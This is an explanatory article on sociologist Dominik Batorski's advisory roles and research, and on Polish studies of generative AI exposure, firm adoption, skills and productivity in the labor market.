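# Dominik Batorski on AI, automation and the Polish labor market

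## Batorski's public roles and his research on work

Dominik Batorski is a Polish sociologist and data scientist at the University of Warsaw who studies how digital technology and artificial intelligence (AI) affect users, markets and public institutions. He also advises several Polish state bodies, including, since 2026, a council that makes recommendations to the prime minister on technology and growth. His main published research on employment predates the current wave of AI and covers the contracts, job security and job satisfaction of educated Polish workers. Chatbots can now do part of these workers' office tasks.

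People who discuss AI and jobs often confuse the following terms. Generative AI, such as a chatbot, produces text, images or computer code on request. Automation is the transfer of individual tasks from people to machines, so a firm can automate invoice entry and still employ the accountant. Exposure is the degree to which AI could do or change the tasks of an occupation. A heavily exposed occupation will not necessarily lose jobs, because its workers may instead get more done. Adoption is a firm's actual use of AI, as opposed to its interest in AI or plans to use it. Reskilling is training for different tasks or a different job.

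### Advisory posts

Batorski is an assistant professor at ICM, the university's Interdisciplinary Centre for Mathematical and Computational Modelling. His official biography, ICM UW's *Dominik Batorski, PhD, DSc*, lists labor markets and productivity among his research interests, along with survey methods, social networks and the traces people leave on online platforms.

Since 2024 he has chaired the council of CBOS, Poland's Centre for Public Opinion Research, and sat on the council of the Polish Economic Institute (PIE), a state research institute. In 2025 he joined the Scientific Statistical Council, which serves the president of Statistics Poland, the national statistics office. He belonged to the scientific council of NASK, a state research institute for digital technology, in 2023 and 2024, and he still helps NASK develop analytical tools for public policy. He also sat on two ministerial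 councils on digital affairs, in 2011–2013 and 2016–2017.

Some of these institutions, where Batorski holds council seats, publish the figures that Poles quote about AI and jobs, but he is not listed as an author of the two reports described here. NASK's *Generatywna sztuczna inteligencja a polski rynek pracy* ("Generative AI and the Polish labor market"; Troszyński, Berg and colleagues, 2025) is the source of an estimate, quoted by the labor ministry, MRPiPS, that 30.3% of Polish jobs have some exposure. PIE's *AI na polskim rynku pracy* ("AI on the Polish labor market"; Korgul, Witczak and Święcicki, 2024) counted about 3.68 million people in the 20 most exposed occupations, as TVP Info reported. In 2025, Batorski and I. Sadowski wrote a paper for CBOS on how representative its survey data are and how well they predict.

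The Council for the Future (Rada Przyszłości) brings him closer to government. Prime Minister Donald Tusk presented it on 10 February 2026 and gave it a legal basis on 31 March with an order, *Zarządzenie nr 26 Prezesa Rady Ministrów w sprawie Rady Przyszłości* in Monitor Polski (2026), the official gazette. The order charges the council with finding systemic changes that would turn Poland into a highly developed economy with a strong technology base. It lists seven tasks in particular:

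- draw up a plan for universities and research institutes to produce more high-quality intellectual property;
- propose ways, including new laws, to shorten the path from research to a product sold at scale;
- identify barriers to testing and deploying innovations;
- propose better uses of public money to draw private capital, scientists and entrepreneurs into national programs and technology companies;
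- propose changes that would make it easier to recruit talented scientists, expand infrastructure and release data safely for research and business;
- propose ways to tie start-ups, investors, universities, institutes and firms together;
- propose changes to public procurement that would create demand for innovation.

The list does not include employment, wages or reskilling. But the government's announcement, *Future Council* on gov.pl (2026), names "human capital" as one basis for growth, which gives a member some room to bring up jobs and skills.

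Andrzej Domański, the minister of finance and economy, chairs the council, which has 18 other members. Many are founders or executives of technology companies, including the payments firm Klarna, the voice-AI firm ElevenLabs and the satellite firm ICEYE. The council also includes a few academics, a virologist who runs a science foundation, and the astronaut Sławosz Uznański-Wiśniewski. Gov.pl describes only Batorski as a sociologist and no member as a representative of employees.

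An adviser on this council can make proposals but not decisions. The order in Monitor Polski defines the council as an auxiliary body of the prime minister. Members settle their positions by agreement, with at least half of them present. The order does not oblige the prime minister to follow those positions, or let the council issue rules, run spending programs or bind a ministry. Members work unpaid and meet in person at least once a quarter. They can ask for an item on the agenda or for an outside expert to attend, but the chair sets the agenda, sends the invitations, commissions studies and reports to the prime minister. Government bodies must cooperate with the council and supply the documents it needs, within their powers and the rules on confidentiality.

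### Knowledge workers before generative AI

Batorski's research on work consists mainly of three papers with Aleksandra Wilczyńska and Joan Torrent-Sellens, of the Open University of Catalonia. All three papers are about knowledge workers, people whose jobs mainly involve handling information and applying expertise. *Work related well-being*, Wilczyńska's doctoral thesis, which Batorski and Torrent-Sellens supervised, covers the papers' three topics and a fourth, how long hours and technology at home affect family life.

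Poland suited the subject because so many of its workers lacked a permanent contract. Around 27% of employees were on temporary contracts in 2011 and 2013, the highest share in Europe and nearly twice the EU average of 14%. About 14% of the workforce were own-account workers (self-employed people without staff). The researchers wanted to know whether such flexible work made people unhappy in itself, or only when it was insecure. The European Commission was then promoting "flexicurity", a policy of loosening contracts while protecting workers' incomes and their chances of finding another job.

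The first two papers use data from Social Diagnosis, a large household survey of living conditions in Poland. Batorski sat on the council that ran it. *Employment Flexibility and Job Security as Determinants of Job Satisfaction* (Wilczyńska, Batorski and Torrent Sellens 2015, in print 2016) uses the 2011 and 2013 waves. It excludes people without work, farmers and employers with staff, and then everyone with incomplete answers, most of whom had not given their income. That left 16,254 observations, including 3,821 of knowledge workers.

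A person counted as a knowledge worker if they had a job in one of the top three groups of the international classification of occupations (managers, professionals, and technicians or associate professionals), had at least a bachelor's degree, and used a computer. Any one of these conditions alone would include people who are not knowledge workers, such as the manager of a small shop or a graduate in a job that needs no degree.

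The group defined this way matters now because much of what it produces is text, analysis and code, which generative AI also produces. The definition comes from earlier work that described tasks requiring "expert thinking and complex communication skills with the assistance of computers". PIE's list of the most exposed occupations, as TVP Info gives it, includes lawyers, finance specialists, programmers and academics, most of whom would pass the three tests. The papers predate ChatGPT and do not measure AI. The newest data in the first two are from 2013, and the third came out in 2020. They describe how this group reacted to insecurity from older causes.

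#### Insecure income

The 2015 paper starts from a theory that defines job satisfaction as the gap between a worker's actual job and the job they expected. This is written as JS = U(e) − U(e\*), where e is the actual job, e\* is the expected one and U is the value, or utility, of each to the worker. If U is linear, the gap becomes a weighted sum over the features of the job, such as pay or security, and a regression can estimate the weights. A worker is satisfied when the sum is above zero.

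Wilczyńska and colleagues estimated the weights with logistic regression, separately for knowledge workers and for everyone else. The method gives odds ratios. The odds of being satisfied are the probability of being satisfied divided by the probability of not being satisfied, and a ratio of 0.5 means that a given circumstance halves those odds while the other variables stay fixed. The 2011 estimates were these:

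| Circumstance | Knowledge workers | Other workers |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain source of income (permanent staff) | 0.381 | 0.604 |
| Too many duties to cope with | 0.819 | 0.580 |
| Unjust treatment at work | 0.343 | 0.533 |
| Income twice as high | 1.214 | 1.397 |
| Temporary rather than permanent contract, income secure | 1.153 (not significant) | 0.929 (not significant) |
| Own-account rather than permanent, income secure | 7.669 | 1.260 (not significant) |

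A value of 0.381 means that a permanent knowledge worker with a 60% chance of being satisfied would have about a 36% chance if their income became uncertain and nothing else changed.

The authors had expected the opposite pattern. They reasoned that knowledge workers value mobility and can easily find another job, so insecurity should trouble them less than it troubles others. That held only for overwork. Uncertain income and unjust treatment went with a larger drop in satisfaction among knowledge workers. The authors' explanation is that knowledge workers expect more security and so miss it more. This may well be right, but the regressions contain no measure of what anyone expected, and the same theory had served to predict the reverse. (Comparing odds ratios between two separately estimated groups is also a little risky, since their size depends on how much each model leaves unexplained.)

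The most striking estimate in the table, an odds ratio of 7.669, is also the least reliable. It suggests that knowledge workers flourish when they work for themselves, provided their income feels safe. But own-account workers made up 5.2% of the knowledge workers in the 2011 wave, and only 28.6% of those felt safe about their income, which comes to about 28 people. The published standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1.4 to 41. In the 2013 wave, the estimate falls to about 2.4, based on about 25 people. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is very uncertain.

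Over 70% of own-account knowledge workers were unsure of their income. The odds of satisfaction for this group were about 1.27 times the odds for permanent staff who were also unsure of their income, but only about half the odds for permanent staff who were not. The paper's policy conclusion is therefore that flexible work is a good option for knowledge workers only if their security is assured.

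Respondents graded their satisfaction on six levels, and the paper counts only the top two as satisfied, so "not satisfied" includes the more than one-third of the sample who called themselves "quite satisfied". None of the three insecurity questions asked how likely respondents were to lose their job. The regressions compare different people at one point in time, so they cannot rule out that unhappy workers see more to worry about.

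The two waves provide a baseline from before the spread of AI chatbots. Between 2011 and 2013, as Polish growth slowed, the share of knowledge workers who were unsure of their income rose from 46.6% to 54.6%, and the share who were satisfied fell from 55.4% to 51.3%. Since insecurity in this group could rise by eight points in two years without chatbots, any attempt to attribute a rise today to AI has to allow for other causes.

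#### Unfair treatment and the type of contract

In *Job Satisfaction of Knowledge Workers* (2017), Wilczyńska, Batorski and Torrent-Sellens added the 2009 wave and looked more closely at fairness. The sample grew to 23,942 observations, including 5,049 of knowledge workers. The definition of a knowledge worker changed slightly, requiring a person to use the internet to gather material for work or study instead of requiring computer use. The key question was whether others at work had treated the respondent unfairly in recent months, and about half the respondents in each group said yes.

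Unfair treatment was the strongest factor in both models. In 2009 it multiplied the odds of satisfaction by 0.272 among permanent knowledge workers and by 0.319 among other permanent workers, a difference the paper describes as small. Contract type made a larger difference among knowledge workers, with a weaker effect of 0.47 for those on temporary contracts. Temporary contracts did not soften the effect for other workers. Even without unfair treatment, these workers were less satisfied on temporary contracts, with odds 0.686 times those of permanent staff.

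Wilczyńska and colleagues suggest that temporary knowledge workers care less about a bad boss because the relationship will soon end and they can find another job. The estimated effect varied between waves. As a multiplier on the odds, it was 1.73 in 2009, and the published coefficients imply about 1.18 in 2011 and 1.62 in 2013. These changes are not statistically significant, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that the effect stayed constant.

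A larger gap, acknowledged in the paper, is that the data do not show who chose their contract. In 2013 two-thirds of Poland's temporary workers were temporary because they could not find a permanent job, and by an OECD estimate about 30% of Polish self-employment was bogus, meaning that the "contractor" effectively worked as an employee. The data therefore put a consultant who prefers short projects in the same category as a graduate whose employer forced them off the payroll. The broad occupational groups also hide differences. The law has changed since then too, giving people on temporary labor-code contracts the same notice periods as permanent staff from February 2016.

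#### Unemployment in the occupation

After studying the effects of insecurity, Torrent-Sellens, Batorski and Wilczyńska turned to one of its causes in *Precarious Knowledge Work?* (2020). They asked whether a flexible contract by itself makes a knowledge worker insecure, or only when jobs in that worker's occupation are scarce. They fitted logistic models to a large sample of workers and included the unemployment rate of each occupation. In occupations with low unemployment, temporary workers were not significantly more insecure than permanent ones. Higher unemployment made temporary knowledge workers more insecure but did not affect permanent ones.

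A finding of "not significantly more insecure" does not establish "equally secure", because a sample can be too small to detect a real difference. Still, the result is consistent with the 2015 paper, where a temporary contract made no significant difference to satisfaction once workers felt their income was safe. In both cases, insecurity or dissatisfaction depends on what workers stand to lose and how hard it would be to replace, and the contract matters mostly because it affects these.

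This paper has the clearest implication for AI. If AI raised unemployment in some office occupation, the worry would probably appear first among its temporary workers. That extrapolation could fail, because Torrent-Sellens and colleagues studied ordinary differences in unemployment between occupations, and a technology that threatened a whole occupation might frighten its permanent staff as well.

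### From the digital economy to generative AI

Batorski had worked on technology and the economy before any of these papers. In 2012 he led the research team for *Cyfrowa gospodarka* ("The digital economy"), a report he wrote with Bendyk, Mirosław Filiciak and Adam Płoszaj. It sets out what they saw as the key trends of the digital revolution and, according to its subtitle, offers a diagnosis, forecasts and strategies for responding. A European Social Fund program for developing workers and firms in Mazovia, the region around Warsaw, paid for the work under a heading for help with adaptation and modernization. The report was therefore part of an effort to prepare a regional workforce for technological change, a decade before that change came to mean generative AI.

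His most direct work on generative AI in the workplace concerns a narrow profession, policy evaluation. *Generatywna AI w badaniach* ("Generative AI in research"; Olejniczak, Batorski and Pokorski, 2025), published by PARP, the Polish Agency for Enterprise Development, collects practical applications of the technology in that field. Evaluators are typical knowledge workers who read documents, weigh evidence and write reports for officials.

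One chapter, *Przeglądy źródeł wspierane gen AI* ("Source reviews supported by generative AI"), covers the review of existing sources, which takes up much of an evaluator's time. Olejniczak, Kupiec and Wojtowicz (2025) write that the quality of a review depends on how broad and how good its sources are, and on whether the process is transparent, orderly and repeatable by others.

Generative AI probably makes it easier for an evaluator to widen the pool of documents, because it can digest hundreds of them, but makes repeatability harder to achieve. A chatbot can answer the same request differently on different days and may not explain why it left a document out. An evaluator who uses one therefore takes on the new work of recording requests and checking the results. Evaluation is an exposed occupation in the sense defined above, since AI takes over some of its tasks and creates others.

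In August 2024, PARP had already compared the work of human experts and generative AI on one assignment, an issue paper for the EU's 2021–27 cohesion policy, which funds development in poorer regions (Jędrzejowski and Pokorski 2024, *Efekty pracy wykonanej przez ekspertów i generatywną AI*, "The results of work done by experts and by generative AI"). Pokorski later edited the 2025 volume with Batorski and Olejniczak, but Batorski was not an author of the experiment. Such a test is relevant to exposure because people and a machine do the same assignment. Whether an agency then hires fewer evaluators also depends on how many evaluations it orders and who is responsible for mistakes.

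## Which Polish jobs are exposed to AI

A limited search found no public statement by Batorski on which jobs AI will affect, or on whether jobs will vanish or change. The most detailed estimate for Poland comes from the UN's International Labour Organization and NASK, which Batorski advises. *Raport Otwarcia* ("Opening report"; Gmyrek, Kamiński and colleagues, 2024) began the project by reviewing the structure of the Polish labor market and earlier reports on it. In June 2025, Troszyński and colleagues published the main result, that 30.3% of Polish jobs, or 5.08 million, have some exposure to generative AI. These range from sales jobs in which AI could help with a few tasks to clerical jobs in which it could do most tasks.

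### How the index scores tasks

The ILO–NASK index treats an occupation as a list of tasks. Poland's official classification lists 29,753 tasks for more than 2,500 occupations, too many for people to score one by one. The team therefore had people score a sample and used an AI model to extend the scores to the rest:

1. A group of 1,640 working people, drawn from all the main occupational groups, rated 2,861 tasks from 0 (generative AI has no potential to automate the task) to 100 (it has full potential). At least 20 people rated each task.
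2. The researchers grouped tasks with similar meanings, picked 608 of them and asked Polish and foreign experts to add their own ratings. They corrected those 608 scores and then adjusted the other 2,253 automatically.
3. An AI model used the corrected scores to predict scores for 3,266 tasks in the international classification of occupations.
4. Experts went through the tasks whose new scores differed most from those in an ILO index of 2023 and corrected them by hand.
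5. Using both sets of corrected scores, the model predicted scores for all 29,753 Polish tasks.

Many of the first raters probably knew little about the technology, so the experts' corrections matter. When the team surveyed a separate sample of workers in December 2024, only 19.4% could name a generative AI tool unprompted, though 65.8% recognized at least one on a list. The final scores combine workers' impressions, expert judgment and a model's predictions. The team did not give AI the tasks and grade the results, as PARP did with its issue paper.

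Troszyński and colleagues also compared occupations' average scores from the Polish task list with those from the international one. The correlation was 0.92, which they say confirms that the method is reliable. It shows that the method is consistent, but both sets of scores rest on many of the same human ratings, so any mistake in those ratings would appear in both and the correlation would stay high.

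### From tasks to an occupation

An occupation's level of exposure depends on the mean of its task scores (M) and their standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely the scores spread around the mean. Both use a scale from 0 to 1. The team calls the four levels of exposure "gradients":

| Level | Rule | Jobs | Share of employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient 4 (highest) | M ≥ 0.6 and M − SD ≥ 0.5 | 817,500 | 4.89% |
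| Gradient 3 | 0.5 ≤ M < 0.6 | about 1.4 million | 8.58% |
| Gradient 2 | 0.4 ≤ M < 0.5 and M + SD ≥ 0.5 | about 1.6 million | 9.55% |
| Gradient 1 | M < 0.4 and M + SD ≥ 0.5 | about 1.2 million | 7.32% |
| Minimal or no exposure | M + SD < 0.5 | about 11.6 million | 69.7% |

If an occupation's task scores vary widely, it stays out of Gradient 4, which is for jobs where nearly all the tasks score high. But an occupation with a low mean score still enters Gradient 1 if a few of its tasks score well above the others.

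The invoice clerk (*fakturzystka*) is in Gradient 4. The classification lists seven tasks for this occupation. Issuing sales invoices scores 0.75 and keeping the register of business partners 0.72. Issuing corrected invoices, archiving copies of sales documents and compiling sales registers score 0.68 each. Checking and accepting correction notes and arranging the workstation in line with safety and ergonomic rules score 0.65 each. The mean is 0.69 and the standard deviation about 0.03, so M − SD is about 0.65, above the required 0.5. A roofer's 15 tasks range from 0.08 for laying tiles to 0.35 for reading working drawings and planning materials. Their mean is about 0.14, and the roofer counts as not exposed.

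The clerk's score for arranging the workstation looks wrong. A chatbot cannot move a desk or clear a fire exit, and the roofer's nearest equivalent, organizing the workplace and the routes for moving materials, scores only 0.25. If the clerk's task also scored 0.25, the mean would drop to 0.63 and the standard deviation would rise to about 0.16. M − SD would then be 0.47, and the invoice clerk would miss Gradient 4. The occupation would not fit Gradient 3 either, because that level stops at a mean of 0.6. (The published rules have no place for an occupation with a high mean and a wide spread.)

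A single doubtful task score can change an occupation's exposure level, partly because the mean gives every task the same weight, however many hours it takes. Arranging the desk counts as much as issuing invoices. In a supplement, Troszyński and colleagues publish the index for Polish occupations and suggest that readers check which of the listed tasks they actually do. This is sensible because two people with the same job title can have quite different exposure.

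### From occupations to 5.08 million jobs

The team counted jobs using BAEL, Statistics Poland's quarterly labor force survey. The data cover the last quarter of 2023 and the first three of 2024, when 16.72 million people aged 15–64 were working.

BAEL sorts workers into broader occupational groups than the index does, so the team used estimates, derived from Eurostat data, of how the workers in each group divide among narrower occupations. If a group had 100,000 workers and the estimates placed 30% of them in a Gradient 4 occupation, that would add 30,000 jobs to Gradient 4. The count relies on the international task list because no precise data show how many people work in each of the 2,500 Polish occupations. The invoice clerk's odd score therefore need not affect the count of 5.08 million, but errors in the Eurostat shares would.

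Clerical workers are the most exposed group. About 71% of them, or 900,000 people, work in exposed occupations, and nearly half are in Gradient 4. But professionals, a group that includes doctors, teachers and engineers, hold more exposed jobs (1.65 million), of which about a million are in Gradient 3. Batorski and his co-authors drew many of their knowledge workers from this group. At the other end, 2.3 million industrial and craft workers and 1.25 million people in farming, forestry and fishing have no exposure.

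Women hold 3.02 million of the exposed jobs (39.1% of working women) and men hold 2.05 million (22.8% of working men). The gap is widest in Gradient 4, which has 613,000 women and 204,000 men, mostly because 470,000 of those women are clerks. Among professionals the pattern reverses, with about 41% of men and 23% of women in the top two levels. A retraining program for the most exposed clerks would therefore reach mostly women and miss about 620,000 highly exposed men in professional jobs.

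Younger workers are also more exposed. Among working women, 47.8% of those aged 15–24 are exposed, compared with 26.1% of those aged 55–64. For men in the same age groups, the shares are 22.7% and 15.6%, with a peak of 27% at ages 25–34.

Exposure looks rarer when counted by occupation instead of by worker. Of the 2,539 Polish occupations the team analyzed, about half have no exposure and only 27 are in Gradient 4. Those 27 include telemarketers, proofreaders, bookmakers and passport officials, but also occupations that usually require long training, such as actuaries, statisticians, weather forecasters and mobile app developers.

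### Why PIE's estimate was lower

PIE published its smaller count, 3.68 million people in the 20 most exposed occupations, eight months earlier, in October 2024. Korgul and colleagues also put 1.66 million people in the 20 least exposed occupations, TVP Info reported. Besides lawyers, programmers and academics, the 20 most exposed occupations included mathematicians, secretaries, some civil servants and some managers.

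The totals of 3.68 and 5.08 million were calculated differently, so the gap between them doesn't show growth. PIE counted the people in the top 20 occupations in a ranking. It would have counted them even if AI could do very little of their work, and the total would change if PIE had chosen 15 or 30 occupations. The ILO–NASK figure covers every occupation that passes a threshold, however many there are, so it depends on where the researchers set that threshold. Keeping only Gradients 3 and 4 would give about 2.25 million jobs. Adding Gradient 2 would give about 3.85 million, which is close to PIE's figure, though probably by coincidence.

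Another difference is that PIE's ranking covers AI in general, while the ILO–NASK index covers only generative AI. Both place a lot of educated office work near the top, and this agreement is more informative than either report's total.

### What workers expect

In December 2024, the ILO–NASK project also surveyed 3,200 people aged 15 and over online about what they thought would happen. Of these, 2,168 were working. The team matched the workers' occupations to exposure levels for all but 411 (19%), some of whom had typed in a job title that fitted no single code.

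Workers in more exposed occupations were more pessimistic. In highly exposed occupations (Gradients 3 and 4), 29% thought generative AI would worsen their position in the labor market, compared with 14% in occupations with no exposure. The share expecting their occupation to change greatly or completely within five years was also higher in the highly exposed group, at 29.8% compared with 17.1%.

In that group, 41.3% expected pay in their industry to fall, and 29.3% named job cuts as the greatest threat. A technology that made clerical skills less scarce could lower clerks' wages without removing their jobs, and a count of jobs would not show the drop.

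None of this confirms the index. Professionals and clerks are the groups most familiar with generative AI tools, so they have probably also heard more warnings about them. The Polish public was divided as well. According to TVP Info, 25.8% of respondents in the PIE report expected AI to have a positive effect on the number of jobs, and 33.4% expected a negative one. The remaining two-fifths or so chose neither.

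Before the survey, the team held 48 individual interviews and eight group discussions with six people each. Regular users of generative AI mostly said that it changed work without abolishing it, by taking over routine tasks and leaving time for other tasks. Occasional users and non-users spoke more often of AI replacing people, and some feared that people would no longer be needed at all. Regular users also expected the changes to take longer than the others did.

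Troszyński and colleagues connect these views to experience with the tools. Seniority may also explain them. The individual interviews, mainly with managers and senior officials, included 42 of the roughly 72 regular users but only 6 of the roughly 24 others. Managers may worry less about AI because they decide how their firm uses it. The team warns that the interviews do not represent workers in general.

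### Exposure and job loss

Troszyński and colleagues write that exposure does not mean an occupation will automatically disappear. They say the outcome depends on how much of the job consists of exposed tasks, what new duties appear, and what firms and regulators decide. The labor ministry, MRPiPS, kept this qualification when it quoted the total to parliament, writing of "a certain" degree of exposure, but TVP Info ran PIE's figures under a headline about millions of threatened jobs.

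In another article, TVP Info wrote that 37% of firms had dismissed a worker because of AI, and that graduates were most at risk of losing their jobs. The 37% figure can hardly apply to Polish firms in general, since only 9.4% of workers in the ILO–NASK survey said their workplace had introduced generative AI tools. A high exposure score for graduates would not show that their employers plan to dismiss them.

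Suppose a firm has ten invoice clerks and AI cuts the time for each invoice by 30%. The firm could then issue the same number of invoices with seven clerks. If cheaper invoicing helped it win more business and the number of invoices rose by about 43%, it would still need all ten. The clerk's exposure score of 0.69 doesn't include either percentage. It is not the share of working time that AI would save or the probability of dismissal.

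The scores also become outdated quickly. The team built the 2025 index partly because the technology had advanced since the ILO's 2023 version, and it notes that forecasts from a few years ago are often out of date. AI systems have become considerably more capable since the raters scored the jobs, so some of the scores are probably too low now. A system that produces text and code cannot lay roof tiles, so roofing is likely to keep a low score for longer than most office work.

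The index is least informative about people looking for a first job, because it gives each occupation a single exposure score. A trainee accountant and a chief accountant with the same occupational code get the same score, although the trainee may spend far more of the day on routine entries. The high figures for young women therefore reflect which occupations they work in and do not measure whether AI threatens junior tasks more than senior ones.

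Some of the regular users interviewed described a gradual fall in demand for new workers in some areas. They also worried that recruits who had relied on AI during their education might lack the skills they appeared to have. A firm that needs fewer clerks can stop replacing those who leave, so graduates find fewer openings even though dismissals don't rise. To detect this, researchers would have to track new hires by occupation and age, and compare exposed occupations with unexposed ones where hiring had followed the same trend before chatbots arrived.

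## Skills, productivity and the pace of adoption in Polish firms

A limited search found no interview or public remark by Batorski, before or after he joined the Council for the Future, on reskilling, productivity, competitiveness or the pace of AI adoption in Polish firms. His closest published views are in the opening chapter of *Generatywna AI w badaniach*, the 2025 book on policy evaluation. He wrote the chapter with his co-editors, Olejniczak and Pokorski, for people who commission or carry out research in public institutions, so its advice on skills and adoption applies to private firms only by analogy.

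### Learning by experiment

In that chapter, Olejniczak and colleagues call generative AI a general-purpose technology, one with a broad and lasting effect on many industries and on society. Citing another author, they add that it is spreading at a speed unprecedented in human history. They advise experimenting with it systematically and studying its limits as well as its uses.

The three editors think users currently need to understand how language models work. Early drivers and computer users also had to know something about their machines, but that need passed as the technology matured. A language model writes one fragment at a time and picks each by probability. In the editors' example, a model completing "The cat is sitting on the" might give "chair" a probability of 0.5, "windowsill" 0.3 and "tree" 0.1. Likely text isn't necessarily true, so users have to check the results. They also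 get better results if they define the task precisely and supply the context.

Both skills depend on knowing the subject. An experienced accountant will notice a wrong tax rate that a newcomer would miss. If the editors are right, a short course on writing chatbot prompts would not be enough to reskill an office worker, though they do not draw this conclusion about firms.

They also write that technologies are not deterministic, meaning that people can shape how they use them. An institution should first find out what AI can do in its own tasks, and this experience then gives it a basis for discussing standards. That order suits a research unit that wants to summarize published reports. It is riskier for a firm whose staff might paste customer records into a free chatbot before anyone has set rules. (The book has a separate chapter on data security and confidentiality.)

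### How many firms use AI

The most detailed recent evidence on adoption comes from BKL (Bilans Kapitału Ludzkiego), a recurring Polish study of skills among employers and workers. Brohs, Łubińska and colleagues (2026), in *Sztuczna inteligencja w firmach* ("Artificial intelligence in firms"), describe a project with three stages:

1. From October to December 2024, the team reviewed 127 documents, including earlier studies, public statistics and policy papers.
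2. From January to April 2025, it held 59 in-depth interviews with employers. Fifty of the firms formed 25 pairs of "twins", which were alike in industry, size, geographic reach and innovation but far apart in their use of AI. Thirteen AI experts also took part in two workshops.
3. From June to September 2025, it surveyed 1,822 company presidents, owners, managing directors and heads of IT, mostly by telephone.

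The survey covered only 12 industries, which the team chose as the most likely to adopt AI. The team drew firms at random from the national business register, aimed for about 150 in each industry, and weighted the answers to match the real mix of firms. The results are therefore representative of those industries but probably overstate adoption in the whole economy.

Of the firms surveyed, 23% said they used AI in their business processes. Another 11% planned to, 3% saw potential but had no plans, 27% were undecided and 37% saw no potential. The definition of AI was broad and included image recognition, speech processing and robotics as well as chatbots. This partly explains why the 23% is much higher than the 9.4% of workers in the ILO–NASK survey whose workplace had introduced generative AI. A limited search found no current official adoption rate for Polish firms, and no EU average, to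 compare with the 23%.

Among firms with two to nine workers, 22% used AI, compared with 41% of medium and large firms. Among firms that operated regionally, 14% used it, compared with 32% of those active both in Poland and abroad.

Brohs and colleagues also scored each firm's readiness for AI from 0 to 100. The score is a weighted average of nine factors: processes that AI could support, IT infrastructure, a culture that favors innovation, qualified staff, innovative activity, a digital strategy, external funding, size and geographic reach. The mean was 31. Firms that already used AI averaged 53, and firms that saw no potential in it averaged 19.

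| Industry | Firms using AI | Mean readiness |
|---|---|---|
| IT and telecommunications | 40% | 44 |
| Construction | 29% | 31 |
| Finance and insurance | 26% | 32 |
| Transport and logistics | 26% | 29 |
| Other manufacturing | 26% | 28 |
| Automotive | 17% | 28 |
| Production and repair of equipment | 14% | 31 |
| Modern business services | 12% | 27 |
| Trade | 9% | 28 |

With about 150 firms per industry, each share has a margin of error of roughly five to eight percentage points, and weighting probably widens it. IT is clearly ahead of trade, but construction's second place could easily be due to chance.

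The low figure for modern business services is harder to explain. In Poland, this industry usually means outsourced office work, such as accounting and customer support, much of which scores high on AI exposure. Brohs and colleagues suggest that AI may still be an abstract idea in industries with traditional business models, but that explanation doesn't fit this industry very well. High exposure therefore doesn't reliably predict which firms adopt AI first.

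Readiness doesn't explain the differences in AI use between industries very well either. Construction and trade firms have almost the same mean readiness score, yet construction firms were three times as likely as trade firms to use AI. The score is more useful for describing how prepared individual firms are. Readiness was low in 46% of firms (26 points or less), moderate in 36% (27–45), high in 12% (46–67) and very high in 6% (68 or more). Large exporters score higher partly because the score includes size and geographic reach.

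### Free tools and routine work

Among firms that used AI or planned to, the most common areas for it were planning and logistics (36%) and customer service other than sales (34%). In customer service, AI mostly handled requests, complaints and inquiries. About 30% of the firms named managing data and documents, and 28% named marketing and personalization.

Of the firms already using AI, 64% used free, publicly available tools, 30% used cloud services and 30% had bought ready-made products. A firm whose manager drafts letters with a free chatbot may therefore count as an AI user, just like a manufacturer that has connected AI to its production line. Employees may also use chatbots without telling the managers who answered the survey, which would make the 23% figure too low.

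Free tools are common, which helps to reconcile the survey with the unprecedented speed that Batorski and his co-editors describe. Anyone can start using a chatbot in minutes, but a firm that wants AI to handle its orders has to connect it to other systems, decide who checks the output and change people's duties. Of the surveyed firms that used AI or planned to, 32% said AI was part of their strategic work or planning, and 30% had set aside money for AI projects in 2025.

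Brohs and colleagues observe that some firms begin with scattered experiments and no digital strategy. They treat this as an exploratory stage before a firm builds up its abilities, which is close to the sequence recommended in Batorski's chapter. But each firm answered the survey only once, so the results cannot show how many of the experimenters go on to reorganize their work and how many never go beyond using a free chatbot.

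### Skills, training and obstacles

Only 28% of firms had access to IT staff, in-house or external, who could introduce and maintain AI systems. The share was 47% among firms already using AI and 18% among the rest. Brohs and colleagues describe the 28% as covering firms that use AI or plan to. The three figures are consistent only if undecided firms are included, so other results with the same description may cover some firms that have no plans.

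Firms introducing AI most often relied on outside help (43%) or on their existing staff without creating special posts (33%). Only 22% employed AI specialists. About a fifth of firms had looked for people with AI-related skills in the previous 12 months, and 55% of those firms wanted skills in data processing and analysis.

Most employers were happy with the staff who used AI tools. 64% rated these workers' ability to learn and adapt as high, 60% said the same of their digital skills and their knowledge of the field, and 57% of their data analysis. This is consistent with the shortage of IT staff, because using a tool requires different skills from installing and maintaining one. But the ratings are managers' opinions, not test results, and a manager who knows little about AI may not notice that an employee is using it badly.

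Firms most often responded to a skills gap by training current employees, which 23% did, largely through external courses. This figure counts firms, not workers, so it would include a firm that sent one person on a half-day course. Measuring reskilling would require knowing how many people were trained, for how many hours, and whether their tasks changed afterwards. Firms most often used AI, or planned to, in administrative posts (26%). Clerks are also the most exposed group in the ILO–NASK index, so training them seems especially urgent.

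Employers worried most about a breach of company data and wrong decisions based on AI, with 39% naming each. The most common barriers were security, cost and skills. Many firms also lacked the technical basis for anything beyond a chatbot. Only 44% said they had secure and stable IT infrastructure, 42% said they had modern systems that worked well enough for AI, and 37% said they had enough computing power.

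The state of a firm's records may matter even more. Of the firms, 49% considered their data complete, 51% considered it up to date, and 38% had a policy for managing it. Batorski and his co-editors describe retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches an organization's documents and passes the relevant extracts to the language model along with the user's question. If a firm's price list is out of date, such a system may quote a customer the wrong price even when it works as designed.

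The Polish Development Fund (PFR), a state-owned investment group, has also studied skills and barriers to adoption. Its *Mapa kompetencji AI w Polsce* ("Map of AI skills in Poland") combines consultations, existing data and an online survey. People already interested in AI are more likely to answer such a survey, so it is better for identifying the skills firms want than for estimating how many firms lack them.

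### Time saved and productivity

Saving time was the most common reason for introducing AI (55%), compared with 29% for eliminating errors. Time savings also exceeded expectations most often, at 62%, compared with 24% for higher productivity. Slightly fewer firms reported an increase in revenue (19%) than had expected one (22%).

The gap between saved time and productivity is not surprising. Labor productivity is the value that a firm adds divided by the hours its people work. Suppose ten employees work 400 hours a week and add 40,000 zloty of value, or 100 zloty an hour. AI then saves them 20 hours. The result depends on what happens to those hours:

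- If the staff spend them on work that adds nothing, productivity stays at 100 zloty an hour.
- If the firm cuts paid hours to 380 and produces as much as before, productivity rises to about 105 zloty.
- If the staff use all 20 hours to produce more at the new rate, value added rises to about 42,100 zloty and productivity again reaches about 105 zloty an hour.

All three firms could truthfully tell a survey that AI had saved them time, but only the last two became more productive.

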